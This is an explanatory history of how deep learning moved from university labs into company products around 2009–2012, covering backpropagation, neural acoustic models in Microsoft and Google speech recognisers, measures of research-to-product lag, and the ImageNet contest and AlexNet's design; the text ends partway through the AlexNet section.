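# How deep learning moved from university labs into company products in the early 2010s, and why companies adopted it first

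## Neural networks before 2009 and how to measure adoption

Deep learning is a way of getting a computer to recognise things, such as a spoken word or a dog in a photograph, by training it on examples. The program is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths are learned from the examples. "Deep" means that several layers lie between input and output. Researchers had the core of the method by the late 1980s, but most then dropped it, while a few university groups kept working on it. Between 2009 and 2016, Google, Microsoft and other companies built it into speech recognition, image search and other mass-market products, sometimes within months of the research result.

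Speech products were already using deep networks by October 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won a contest in naming the objects in photographs by a wide margin. Popular histories tend to begin with that win. University researchers in computer vision switched to deep networks almost as fast as companies did, though the same histories often contrast quick companies with slow universities. How accurate that contrast is depends on what the method is, why so many people had abandoned it, and which dates one compares.

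### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a neural network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection) and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the output to the next layer. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* explains the idea with handwritten digits. The network takes in the brightness of every pixel and puts out ten probabilities, one for each digit. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training means showing the network a labelled picture, say a 2, and adjusting the weights so that the probability of "2" rises a little and the others fall. This is repeated with other pictures, thousands or millions of times.

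The hard part of training a neural network is working out which way to adjust a weight in the middle layers, because that weight affects the output through every layer after it. Backpropagation solves this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards.

A network with two weights shows how this works. If the input is 2, a middle unit multiplies it by a weight of 0.5 to get 1, and the output unit multiplies that by a weight of 3 to get 3. If the right answer is 2, the output is too high by 1. The error is half the square of this miss, or 0.5. Calculus gives each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. The output weight's gradient is the miss times the number that the weight multiplied, or 1 × 1 = 1. The middle weight's gradient is the miss times the output weight times the input, or 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Both weights should therefore shrink,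 the middle one six times as much. Subtracting a hundredth of its gradient from each weight changes the output weight to 2.99 and the middle weight to 0.44, which lowers the output to 2.63 and the error to about 0.2.

In a real network a middle unit feeds many others, and the rule adds up what comes back from all of them. Write δ for the change in the error when a unit's summed input rises slightly. For a middle unit j,

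δ_j = f′(z_j) × Σ_k w_jk δ_k

where k runs over the units that j feeds, w_jk is the weight from j to k, and f′(z_j) is the slope of j's own function at its summed input z_j. The gradient of a weight leading into j is δ_j times the number that arrived along that connection. One backward sweep yields the gradient of every weight, for roughly the cost of running the network forwards once or twice. That economy makes it practical to train networks with many weights. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the technique popular in a 1986 paper, though others had found the basic idea before them.

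The usual alternative to a neural network had two steps. Experts first chose what to measure, and these measurements are called hand-designed features. For an image, they might count the edges running in each direction within each small patch; for speech, they might measure the sound's energy in each frequency band. A simpler learning method then used the features to assign each image or sound to a category. A common choice was the support vector machine, which draws the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Only this second step learned from examples, so if the features left out useful information, more examples could not recover it. A neural network learns its features in its early layers, but it needs far more examples and computation.

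### Why most researchers set it aside

Neural networks fell from favour twice. The networks of the late 1950s and 1960s had a single layer of adjustable weights, and in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little such networks could compute. For example, a single-layer network could not compute whether two inputs were the same. Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, and he later recalled fellow students telling him that Minsky and Papert had proved the whole approach to be nonsense (Galanos and Hinton, 2024). Their proofs did not cover deeper networks, which nobody yet had a good way to train.

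Backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers, brought a second wave of enthusiasm that faded in the 1990s, in large part because computers were too slow. In 1998 Yann LeCun, who had spent a year working with Hinton in Toronto, described a network for reading documents that had 60,000 adjustable weights. AlexNet had a similar design but 60 million weights, and according to Understanding AI, no chip of the early 1990s could have trained it. Researchers also had too few images. Caltech 101, which became a standard test collection for computer vision in the 2000s, held about 9,000 images in 101 categories, or about 90 per category. The main advantage of neural networks is that they learn their own features, but with so few examples they have little to learn from, and features chosen by an expert are hard to beat.

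Researchers also had a theoretical worry about backpropagation. Because it reduces the error in small steps, it might end in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that every small change makes worse, although a much better setting exists. Support vector machines carry no such risk, because their training problem has a single minimum that standard software finds. Hinton complained that people held this worry for many years without testing it. They could have measured the curvature of the error around a trained network in all directions to see whether it was at a local minimum or only on a plateau or a saddle, where some direction still led down. "But nobody actually looked," he said. Hinton is hardly neutral, and he was speaking mainly of researchers in symbolic AI, the rival school that built programs from logical rules. Still, it is fair to criticize people for relying on a plausible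 belief instead of an experiment.

The sceptics' doubts were reasonable. LeCun and others had tried neural networks on larger and more complex images, with poor results. A researcher choosing a method in 2005, with a few thousand labelled pictures and an ordinary processor, would have had good reason to pick the support vector machine. A new graduate student who took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 later wrote of coming away with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

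### Reading cheques at Bell Labs

Long before that lecture, a company had used a neural network on a large scale. LeCun joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, in 1988 and worked there on reading handwriting. His networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small learned filters across the whole image. A pen stroke looks much the same anywhere in an image, so the network could reuse a filter instead of learning the stroke separately at each position. It therefore needed far fewer weights, which made training feasible on the computers of the time.

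By the mid-1990s banks were using neural networks to process cheques, and this use reached a mass scale. At one point the networks read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as quoted by Understanding AI.

The line of work then lapsed. The method did not carry over to harder images, some of the people who had worked on it moved to other projects, and AT&T broke itself up in the mid-1990s, after which Bell Labs lost its place at the centre of machine learning. Neither companies nor universities made a general switch to neural networks. This is evidence against the theory that companies adopted deep learning early simply because they are better at spotting useful methods. In the 1990s industry had a working example in commercial use, and most of industry lost interest just as the universities did. Something that was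 missing in 1996 must explain why a few companies took the lead after 2009.

### Four dates that accounts tend to merge

When people call a field "fast" or "slow" to adopt a method, they may have any of four moments in mind.

- The first research result: somebody shows, on a task that others in the field recognise, that the method beats the standard one.
- The first test inside a company: its own staff try the method on its own data.
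- The launch: the method first runs in a product that outside users can use.
- Uptake: most practitioners in a field, or in a company, use the method by default.

Neural networks for reading cheques reached launch, but uptake in computer vision came only after 2012. LeCun worked at Bell Labs, so research and company testing took place in the same organisation, and launch came within several years. Speech recognition developed differently. In Galanos and Hinton, Hinton dates the first result to 2009, when two of his Toronto students, George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed, showed that a neural network did slightly better than the existing technology as an acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that scores how well each speech sound fits a short slice of audio. By 2012 Google had neural network acoustic models running on Android phones.

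That first result came from a university, so industry was not faster by that measure. Companies were faster to launch products, but this comparison means little because university groups seldom run products with millions of users. Dates of uptake allow a meaningful comparison, and which side was faster may differ by field.

A fair comparison between companies and university fields measures uptake in both, counted from the same research result. Comparing a company's launch with a field's uptake makes the company's adoption look much faster than it was. A team of a few dozen engineers can launch a product, while uptake requires most of a scattered profession to change its habits, its software and perhaps its lecture notes. A company may also launch one product on a neural network and run the rest of its business on older statistical methods for years.

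### How long the trip from laboratory to market usually takes

Three years from a student's result to a phone feature sounds quick, and the economist Edwin Mansfield's surveys of American firms give a way to check. For *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Mansfield drew a random sample of 76 major firms in seven manufacturing industries, including information processing, electrical equipment and drugs. The firms accounted for about a third of their industries' sales. He asked their top research executives about the new products and processes they had brought to market between 1975 and 1985. The executives said that about 11 percent of the products and 9 percent of the processes could not have been developed without a delay of a year or more if there had been no recent academic research.

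For those innovations, Mansfield then measured the time between the academic finding and the first commercial introduction. If an innovation needed several findings, he counted from the last one. The mean was 7.0 years, with a standard error of about 0.6. Information processing, the surveyed industry closest to computing, also averaged 7.0 years, while electrical equipment took 5.3, instruments 4.2, drugs 8.8 and metals 9.8. Larger firms tended to take longer. In his fitted equation, each extra billion dollars of annual sales was associated with about 0.38 more years, so a firm outside metals with $10 billion in annual sales would take about nine and a half years. If that pattern held, the very large companies of the 2010s would have been slow to turn academic findings into products.

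Mansfield (1998), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey with 77 firms for 1986 to 1994, replacing oil with machinery, and found that the overall share of innovations that rested on academic research was about the same. The time from basic research to innovation seems to have shortened somewhat, according to the summary of the later survey in Martin and Tang (2007), *The benefits from publicly funded research*. The fall was small for drugs and medical products, where Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *Literature review on time lags in areas relevant to the private sector*, give Mansfield's figures as 8.8 years in the earlier period and 8.5 in the later one.

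Mansfield's seven-year average is a rough benchmark. He counted only research done within fifteen years of the product, which excludes the longest lags and lowers the average. Martin and Tang add that such surveys rely heavily on large firms and on the opinions of research managers, who may be biased about a product or not know its whole history. Because seven years is an average, plenty of ordinary innovations must have taken only three, so a single three-year case is weak evidence of unusually fast adoption. Several such cases in different products would be stronger evidence.

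The choice of starting point makes an even bigger difference. Mansfield's rule measures the lag from the last finding the product needed, which for speech recognition was the 2009 result, so the lag is three years. Counted from the 1986 backpropagation paper, the lag is 26 years, so long that his survey would have excluded the case. Bank cheque reading, also counted from 1986, took about nine or ten years, which is fairly ordinary.

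Citations are another way to measure adoption, and they give a shorter lag. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) used references in scientific papers to trace how ideas spread through the American economy, and found that the most frequent lag between firms and universities averaged about three years. A citation shows that a firm's scientists have read the work and used it in their own research, which is closer to a company's first test of an idea than to a product launch. Google's speech product therefore reached the public in about the time an academic idea normally takes to be cited in a company's papers.

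### Measuring the errors

Dates say when a method arrived, and error rates say why anybody wanted it. Speech researchers use the word error rate: the wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a caller says "please call the bank about my new card this morning", ten words, and the recogniser returns "please call bank about my new car this is morning". It has dropped "the", mistaken "card" for "car" and added "is". Three errors in ten words make 30 percent. (Because added words count, a bad enough transcript can score above 100 percent.)

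If a better recogniser avoids the added word, the error rate falls from 30 percent to 20 percent. That is an improvement of ten percentage points, or a relative error reduction of a third. Researchers usually prefer the relative figure because it lets them compare improvements on easy and hard tasks. It can also make a small change sound large. Going from 5 percent to 4 is a relative reduction of 20 percent, but a user would notice one fewer mistake in every hundred words.

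The usual measure in image contests is top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among a system's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph of a dog on a sofa may be labeled "sofa". By Understanding AI's rounded figures, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 15 percent in 2012, compared with 25 percent for the previous year's winner, a relative reduction of 40 percent.

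## Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012: the first move into products

In 2009, a Toronto group set out to improve a speech recogniser built as a chain of separate parts, which specialists had tuned for decades. A neural network replaced one part, the acoustic model, and the rest stayed almost the same. A company could therefore try the method and keep most of its existing system.

### The parts of a recogniser

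A recogniser looks for the most probable words given a recording. Write O for the audio and W for a candidate sequence of words. By Bayes' rule, a standard identity in probability, the best W is the one that maximises

p(O | W) × p(W)

Here p(O | W) is the probability of the audio if the speaker said those words, and p(W) is the probability of someone saying them at all. Suppose p(O | W) for a mumbled command is 1.5 times as high for "call dad" as for "call mom", but people say "call mom" three times as often. The product p(O | W)p(W) is then twice as large for "call mom", so the recogniser picks it.

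Software first turns the recording into features. Every 10 milliseconds, it takes a window of about 25 milliseconds and reduces it to a few dozen numbers that describe the sound's energy at different frequencies. Each window gives one frame, so a second of speech becomes a hundred frames. Most systems used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), hand-designed features that leave out much of the sound on the assumption that it does not help tell words apart.

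In *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning* (2013), Vincent Vanhoucke, who had been technical lead of Google's research on speech recognition quality, explains the next parts with a phone that accepts only two commands, "call mom" and "call dad". A pronunciation dictionary lists the sounds in each word (m, aa, m for "mom" and d, ae, d for "dad"). The language model supplies p(W), which here is just the probability that "mom" or "dad" follows "call". In a working product, the language model has more than 100 million tokens, and engineers estimate its probabilities from billions of examples.

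A sound changes as the speaker makes it and depends on the sounds around it. Engineers therefore divided each sound into a beginning, a middle and an end, and made separate versions for different neighbours. A triphone is a sound together with its neighbours on both sides. Many triphones were too rare to learn from, so similar ones shared data. The system had between 1,000 and 10,000 states, each representing one stage of one sound in one kind of surroundings.

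The hidden Markov model (HMM) represents each candidate phrase as a chain of these states. At each frame, the speaker either stays in the current state or moves on to the next, so someone who drags out the vowel in "mom" stays in the vowel's middle state for more frames. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only frames, and the software has to work out which state produced each one. For each candidate phrase, it searches for the path through the chain that gives the largest product of frame scores and probabilities of staying or moving on. The acoustic model supplies the frame scores, p(frame | state), for every state under consideration, a hundred times a second.

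### What the Gaussian mixture did

In 2009 nearly everyone computed those scores with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which describes the frames belonging to one state as a sum of bell curves:

p(x | s) = Σ_m c_m N(x; μ_m, σ_m)

where x is the frame's list of features, N is a bell curve with a centre μ_m and a width σ_m for each feature, and the weights c_m add up to one. Different people pronounce the same vowel differently, and each bell curve can cover one cluster of pronunciations. One GMM system that Microsoft later used for comparison had 9,304 states with 40 curves each. With 39 features per frame, each curve needs 39 centres, 39 widths and a weight, which makes 29.4 million numbers to learn in all.

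GMMs were popular for practical reasons. Engineers could divide the training among many machines, and Vanhoucke estimates that they could fit more than 50 million parameters to a billion frames in a few days. Recognition needed little computation because the software calculated only the curves for states that the search was considering. Systems could also adapt to a speaker by transcribing a recording, shifting the model towards that person's voice and transcribing the recording again. By the late 2000s the best systems made several such passes, and Vanhoucke thinks their complexity kept newcomers out of the field.

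Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) made the case against GMMs in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint paper from research groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Their example is a set of points close to the surface of a sphere. A centre and a radius describe the sphere, but it takes a very large number of bell curves to cover its surface. They argue that speech also has a simpler structure than a window of hundreds of numbers suggests, because a speaker produces it by moving a fairly small number of things, such as the tongue and lips. A single curve in a GMM also has to account for everything in the frame, which is inefficient if two things happen at once. The kind of bell curve that is practical to compute works well only on features that vary independently of each other. MFCCs roughly meet that condition, which is one reason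 engineers used them.

### How a network fits into the old system

A neural network can take in a wide window of frames, typically 11, and put out a probability for every state. These probabilities are p(state | audio), whereas the HMM needs p(audio | state). Bayes' rule connects them:

p(audio | state) = p(state | audio) × p(audio) / p(state)

The term p(audio) is the same for every state at a given moment, so it doesn't affect which path scores highest, and engineers drop it. This leaves the network's output divided by p(state), the share of training frames that belong to that state.

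Suppose that for one frame the network gives state A a probability of 0.6 and state B a probability of 0.3. A accounts for 30 percent of the training frames and B for 5 percent. Dividing each probability by the state's share of the training frames gives A a score of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and B a score of 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. The frame fits B three times as well, even though the network gave A the higher probability. Without the division, the system would count A's frequency too heavily, since the dictionary and the language model already reflect how often sounds occur. Hinton and colleagues found that the division made little difference on some tasks but could matter a great deal when one kind of frame, such as silence, was very common.

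Nelson Morgan, Hervé Bourlard and others were already publishing on this combination of a network and an HMM, called the hybrid method, by 1993. Their networks had a single middle layer, and the gain over GMMs was too small for anyone to rebuild a working system.

Engineers also used the GMM system to train the network that replaced it. Each training frame needed a label giving its state, and no human could label millions of frames by hand. They instead had the existing recogniser line up each recording with its known transcript, a step called forced alignment, and used the result as the labels. Microsoft researchers found that labels from a more accurate GMM system produced a more accurate network. A company with a good GMM system was therefore well placed to adopt neural networks, since it already had the dictionary, language model, search software and training labels.

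### Toronto, 2009: a small gain on a small test

Abdel-rahman Mohamed was a doctoral student of Gerald Penn, a computational linguist at Toronto, when one of Hinton's lectures gave him the idea of applying deep networks to speech. The networks needed too much computation for ordinary processors, according to the University of Toronto's *Leading breakthroughs in speech recognition software at Microsoft, Google, IBM*. Hinton and Mohamed brought in George Dahl, who had worked out how to train networks efficiently on GPUs, the graphics chips in gaming computers.

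They tested the idea on TIMIT, a set of about three hours of recorded sentences that was small enough for many experiments. Their networks had up to eight middle layers with a few thousand units each, far more than earlier speech networks. At the time researchers found networks this deep hard to train from random starting weights, so the group began with a stage called pretraining, which ignores the labels and teaches each layer to model the patterns in the layer below. Training feeds a frame into the layer, lets its units switch on or off, rebuilds the input from those units and then computes the units again from the rebuilt input. The weight between input i and unit j then changes by

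Δw_ij = ε (⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_recon)

where ε is a small step size, v_i and h_j are the activities of the input and the unit, and the angle brackets are averages, first over real data and then over the rebuilt version. A connection grows stronger if its two ends are active together more often for real sound than for the layer's imitation of it. After pretraining every layer, the group added an output layer and trained the whole network with ordinary backpropagation.

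Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton presented the work at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2009. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the network as only slightly better than the best single system then in the literature. Hinton told the university's news office that the results were "significantly better", but he has since settled on "only slightly better". Researchers also had reason to doubt that even this gain would carry over to large vocabularies and noisier recordings. Improvements on TIMIT often did not, and at about the same time Tara Sainath's group matched the Toronto gain on TIMIT with established techniques from large recognisers. Dahl remembered the audience as excited but with "healthy skeptical concern".

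Li Deng of Microsoft Research was among the doubters. According to Vanhoucke, Deng reviewed the paper, did not believe "a word" of it and asked for confusion tables, which list how often a system mistakes each sound for another. Vanhoucke worked at Google, so this is a rival's second-hand anecdote, but it is compatible with Deng's own history. The Toronto network had narrowly beaten a hidden trajectory model that Deng had developed with colleagues at Microsoft. Researchers there compared the two systems' errors and found very different patterns, even though the totals were close. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury give this difference as the reason for studying the networks further. The different mistakes meant that the systems must be picking up different information, so there was more to learn from the network than its small lead suggested.

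### The students go to the companies

In 2010 Microsoft invited Dahl and Mohamed to its research laboratory in Redmond as interns. Mohamed also worked with IBM, and Navdeep Jaitly, another Toronto student, went to Google in the summer of 2011. The companies got the method along with people who already knew how to make it work, at a time when many of the settings were still guesswork. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that training was too slow, even on GPUs, to find out which parts of the method mattered.

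Microsoft's first large test used 24 hours of recordings from its Bing mobile voice search, full of noise, music, accents and hesitations. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) describes the main technical change. The Toronto network had predicted the stages of single sounds without regard to their neighbours. Microsoft's network predicted the shared triphone states that the company's recogniser already used (761 in this test), which take the neighbouring sounds into account. This made the network more accurate and let the recogniser's search software run largely unchanged.

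The network got 69.6 percent of whole sentences right, against 63.8 percent for a strong GMM system, a relative reduction in sentence errors of 16 percent. Doubling the labelled recordings to 48 hours raised accuracy to 71.7 percent. When the team used the extra recordings only for pretraining, without their labels, accuracy rose by just 0.2 points, to 69.8 percent.

Dong Yu, who had worked with Dahl in Redmond, presented the results on a visit to Microsoft's laboratory in Asia in October 2010. Frank Seide, a researcher there, was intrigued, and the two began to scale up the method. They moved to Switchboard, a public collection of recorded telephone conversations that speech groups widely used to compare their systems. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) reported a word error rate of 18.5 percent, against 27.4 percent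 for the GMM system, a reduction of about a third. The network had seven middle layers of 2,048 units and was trained on 309 hours of audio.

Their intermediate results help explain why the hybrid method had disappointed people in the 1990s. A network with one wide middle layer and 43.6 million weights, given one frame at a time, had an error rate of 29.4 percent, which was worse than the GMM's. Adding the five neighbouring frames on each side lowered the rate to 25.7 percent, and arranging about the same number of weights in seven layers lowered it to 19.6 percent. Using the new network to redo the labels and removing the least important weights lowered it by about one more percentage point. Depth therefore contributed the largest share of the gain, though a shallow network of that size would already have beaten the GMM if given the surrounding frames.

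On Switchboard, the strongest system built with the older methods had an error rate of 18.6 percent. It was trained on 2,000 hours of audio, adapted to each speaker and combined several passes over each recording. The network matched it with a single pass and less than a sixth of the training audio.

### Google's summer project

In three months, by Vanhoucke's account, Jaitly's project at Google cut the word error rate by 10 percent relative to the existing system, and the early experiment would have taken a year on an ordinary processor. Hinton and colleagues put the speed-up from a GPU at between ten and a hundred times. Hinton had been making the same point since 2009. He told Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, a podcast interview, that he had advised a thousand people at NIPS to buy Nvidia's chips and then asked the company for a free one, which it declined to give him.

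Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) described the finished version in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. Google's production recogniser labelled the training data, 5,870 hours of recordings from Voice Input, the service that turned speech on a phone into searches, messages and commands. At a hundred frames a second, that is about two billion training examples. The network's input was 11 frames of 40 energy readings each, with no MFCC step, and it had four middle layers of 2,560 units and 7,969 output states. These sizes give about 41 million weights, half of them leading into the output layer.

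On recordings from the live service, the network had a word error rate of 12.3 percent, compared with 16.0 percent for Google's best GMM system. This 23 percent relative reduction understates the network's advantage because Google had trained the GMM on far more audio. Combining the two systems lowered the error rate to 11.8 percent. On YouTube videos, where people may talk about anything and the language model helps less, the network lowered the error rate from 52.3 percent to a still high 47.6 percent.

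Google also had to make the network fast enough for a phone service. A GMM system skips the states that the search has ruled out, but a network uses nearly all its weights on every frame. In one test an unoptimised network took 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, so the delay would have grown as the user talked. Storing each weight in 8 bits and using the processor's instructions for handling many small numbers at once cut this to 0.21 seconds, with no loss of accuracy. A GPU took 0.066 seconds.

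Pretraining, the students' most original contribution, mattered chiefly because it persuaded researchers to try deep networks again, but the step itself proved mostly unnecessary. On TIMIT it had lowered the error from 23.4 percent to 22.4. On Switchboard it lowered the error by less than one point, and by even less in networks with five or more layers. Researchers found that with plenty of labelled speech, they could start from random weights if they chose the scale of the weights carefully. In slides from 2013, Vanhoucke called pretraining "essentially irrelevant" and gave the credit to GPUs and data.

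### What the four groups reported together

By 2012 the groups had enough results to publish jointly, which Hinton calls "quite rare" in this field. Hinton and colleagues collected the large-vocabulary tests from Microsoft, Google and IBM. The relative reductions below are calculated from the error rates in those tests.

| Task | Hours of training audio | GMM error (%) | Deep network error (%) | Relative error reduction (%) |
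|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32.5 |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 31.8 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 6.9 |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | 16.0 |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0 (far more audio) | 12.3 | 23.1 |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 9.0 |

The network outperformed the GMM in every comparison, but the size of the gain varied nearly fivefold, partly because the GMM systems differed. IBM's broadcast-news GMM already used speaker-adapted features and several rounds of refinement, while the Switchboard GMM in the table ran in one pass without speaker adaptation. Later experiments showed that speaker adaptation helped large networks only a little, so a network already provided much of the benefit that GMMs got from the extra passes. In 2012, a company could reasonably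 expect a gain of between 7 and 33 percent, with the lower end more likely if it had spent years refining its old system.

The groups promoting the method ran the tests, so the results call for some caution. Switchboard is the best safeguard, since it is public and others had published results on the same test sets. The same paper also reported a strong competitor's better result on TIMIT. Using the same MFCC features, a well-tuned GMM system had an error rate of 21.7 percent, against 22.4 percent for the six-layer network, though the network was predicting simpler states that ignored neighbouring sounds. Networks reached 20.7 percent when researchers fed them the plainer energy readings that GMMs handle badly, because the hand-designed features had been discarding information that a deep network could use.

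### Two launches and two claims to be first

On June 14, 2012, Microsoft announced that its Audio Video Indexing Service, which transcribed recordings so that customers could search them, now ran on deep neural networks. Knies (2012), in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, a post on the company's research blog, wrote that no company had released a speech recogniser based on deep networks in a commercial product before. In tests, the networks had made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors and taken about 30 percent less processing time than the best GMM methods. Although a network needs a lot of computing per frame, it saved time because it transcribed each file in one pass, while the older method needed several to adapt to the speaker.

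Google followed that summer with version 4.1 of its Android phone software, nicknamed Jelly Bean. On August 6 Vanhoucke (2012), in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, told users that when they spoke to their phones, they were probably talking to a neural network. He reported that the error rate had fallen by over 20 percent, in line with the 23 percent in the paper by Jaitly and colleagues. Google launched the system before that paper was presented at a conference in September, and Vanhoucke was pleased to bring the work "to our users first". Microsoft had published first, as is usual, and released its product about ten months after Seide's conference paper.

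In his 2013 slides, Vanhoucke credits Google with the first "user-facing" system of this kind. This is compatible with Microsoft's claim if "user-facing" means that people spoke to the system themselves, since Microsoft's indexing service processed recordings that its customers supplied. But those customers were outside users of a product, so Microsoft launched first, only weeks before Google. Google's launch matters more to how deep learning entered mass products because it reached far more people.

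The companies' published error reductions also need care, because the two companies tested on different recordings against different baselines, so the numbers can't show which had the better recogniser. A slide from a lecture by Yu (2012) shows Microsoft's claim for the indexing service next to Vanhoucke's remark to a journalist that Google had seen "between 20 and 25 percent improvement" in word errors. Rick Rashid, Microsoft's chief research officer, told an audience in Asia that the breakthrough had improved recognition by about 30 percent. He gave the example of errors falling from between 20 and 25 percent of words to roughly 15 percent, so the 30 percent is probably a relative reduction in errors. That is close to the Switchboard result and well above what Knies reported for the product, probably because Knies compared the network with the best GMM methods, which adapted to the speaker,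 while the Switchboard comparison used a simpler GMM method.

Google took the method from Jaitly's internship to Android phones in about a year. The companies were still improving the method when they launched it. By the end of 2013, Seide (2013) had reported a relative error reduction of over 40 percent on Switchboard in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. Seide called this arguably the largest gain that a single technology had brought to speech recognition.

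Microsoft's launch came about four months before the ImageNet result of October 2012, and Google's post came about two months before it. Hinton told Mitchell that the speech results made little impression on the public, though the big speech groups were convinced by 2010. When a Toronto network then won at image recognition, the large companies were already using the method in their products. In Hinton's view, they concluded that it would work for perception in general.

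## The 2012 ImageNet result and how computer-vision researchers responded

Most computer-vision researchers accepted neural networks within about two years, even though a network replaced nearly everything they had built. In speech products, networks replaced only one part of the recogniser, and specialists kept the rest. It helped acceptance in vision that the decisive test took place in the ImageNet contest, which vision researchers had set up themselves, on photographs they already considered difficult.

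### Building ImageNet

In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, a new computer-science professor at Princeton, began to collect far more labelled photographs than anyone in the field was using. As a doctoral student, Li had built Caltech 101, which had 9,000 images. PASCAL VOC, then the main yearly contest in object recognition, still had 19,737 images of 20 kinds of object in 2010. Li was struck by an estimate that a person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and chose 22,000 categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words.

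Princeton undergraduates would have needed more than 18 years to sort the pictures, so Li turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and finished in about two years, with three people checking each image. Colleagues doubted the project, and a mentor told Li, "you've taken this idea way too far", according to Understanding AI, which draws on Li's memoir. In 2009 the field's main conference accepted the ImageNet paper only as a poster. By 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' history of the contest that Li built on the collection.

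The ImageNet challenge ran from 2010 and used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and 50,000 more for checking their methods. They submitted five guesses for each of 150,000 test images. From 2011 on, the organisers kept the test labels secret so entrants could not tune their systems to them.

### The winners of 2010 and 2011

Company laboratories led the winning teams in the first two years of the ImageNet competition, and both teams used hand-designed features. NEC's American laboratory, working with the University of Illinois and Rutgers, won in 2010 with a top-5 error of 28.2 percent. Xerox's European laboratory won in 2011 with 25.8 percent.

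The Xerox system shows how much expertise went into such an entry. Its software began by measuring small patches all over the picture. The standard measurement, called SIFT, divides a patch into a 4 by 4 grid and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. An image yields thousands of patches, and the software had to turn them into one list of fixed length. The Xerox team did this with a Fisher vector. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, the kind of model that speech groups used for sounds, to patches from many images. For each new image they then computed how far its patches lay from the centre of each bell curve m:

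G_m = 1 / (N √c_m) × Σ_n γ_n(m) (x_n − μ_m) / σ_m

Here N is the number of patches, x_n is the description of patch n, and γ_n(m) is the probability that the patch belongs to curve m. Curve m has weight c_m, centre μ_m and width σ_m. A similar sum covers the widths. With 256 curves and descriptions shortened to 64 numbers, the two sums give a list of 256 × 64 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per image. The team compressed these lists and trained 1,000 support vector machines on them, one per category, which was the only step that used the labels.

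Systems built on hand-designed features improved slowly. The winning scores from 2010 and 2011 are not strictly comparable because the organisers changed 321 of the categories between the two contests. On the 2010 images, the lowest error rate published by 2012 was 25.7 percent, about two and a half points below the winning score two years earlier. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms.

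### How AlexNet worked

Ilya Sutskever, a student of Hinton's at Toronto, was convinced that a large neural network would win the contest. Hinton told Mitchell that he had not really wanted to work on it himself. Alex Krizhevsky, another of his students, had already written fast GPU code for recognising tiny images, and Hinton bought him two graphics cards, which Krizhevsky ran in his bedroom. The team called itself SuperVision, and its network later became known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes the network's design and is a reprint of the 2012 paper with a new opening and ending.

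The input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The network multiplies a filter's weights by the matching patch of the picture, adds up the results, moves four pixels along and repeats. This gives a 55 by 55 grid of outputs for each filter, or 290,400 outputs. All positions share the same filters, so the layer needs about 35,000 weights instead of the roughly 105 million it would need if every output had its own.

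Four more convolutional layers follow, with 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters. After three of the five, a step called max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. The final grid of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers feeds two layers of 4,096 units, in which every unit connects to every output of the layer before. The last layer has 1,000 units, one per category, and turns their sums z into probabilities:

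p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

About 38 million of AlexNet's 60 million weights connect the final grid of convolutional features to the first layer of 4,096 units. The convolutional layers have only about 2.3 million weights, but removing any one of the middle convolutional layers made the network's first guess wrong about two percentage points more often, so depth mattered to its accuracy.

The team made a network of this size trainable partly by using rectified linear units, which output max(0, x), where older networks used an S-shaped function such as tanh. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of this function at each layer. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01, so two such layers reduce the signal to about a ten-thousandth of its size. A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 for any positive input. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with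 these units reached a training error of 25 percent six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older functions.

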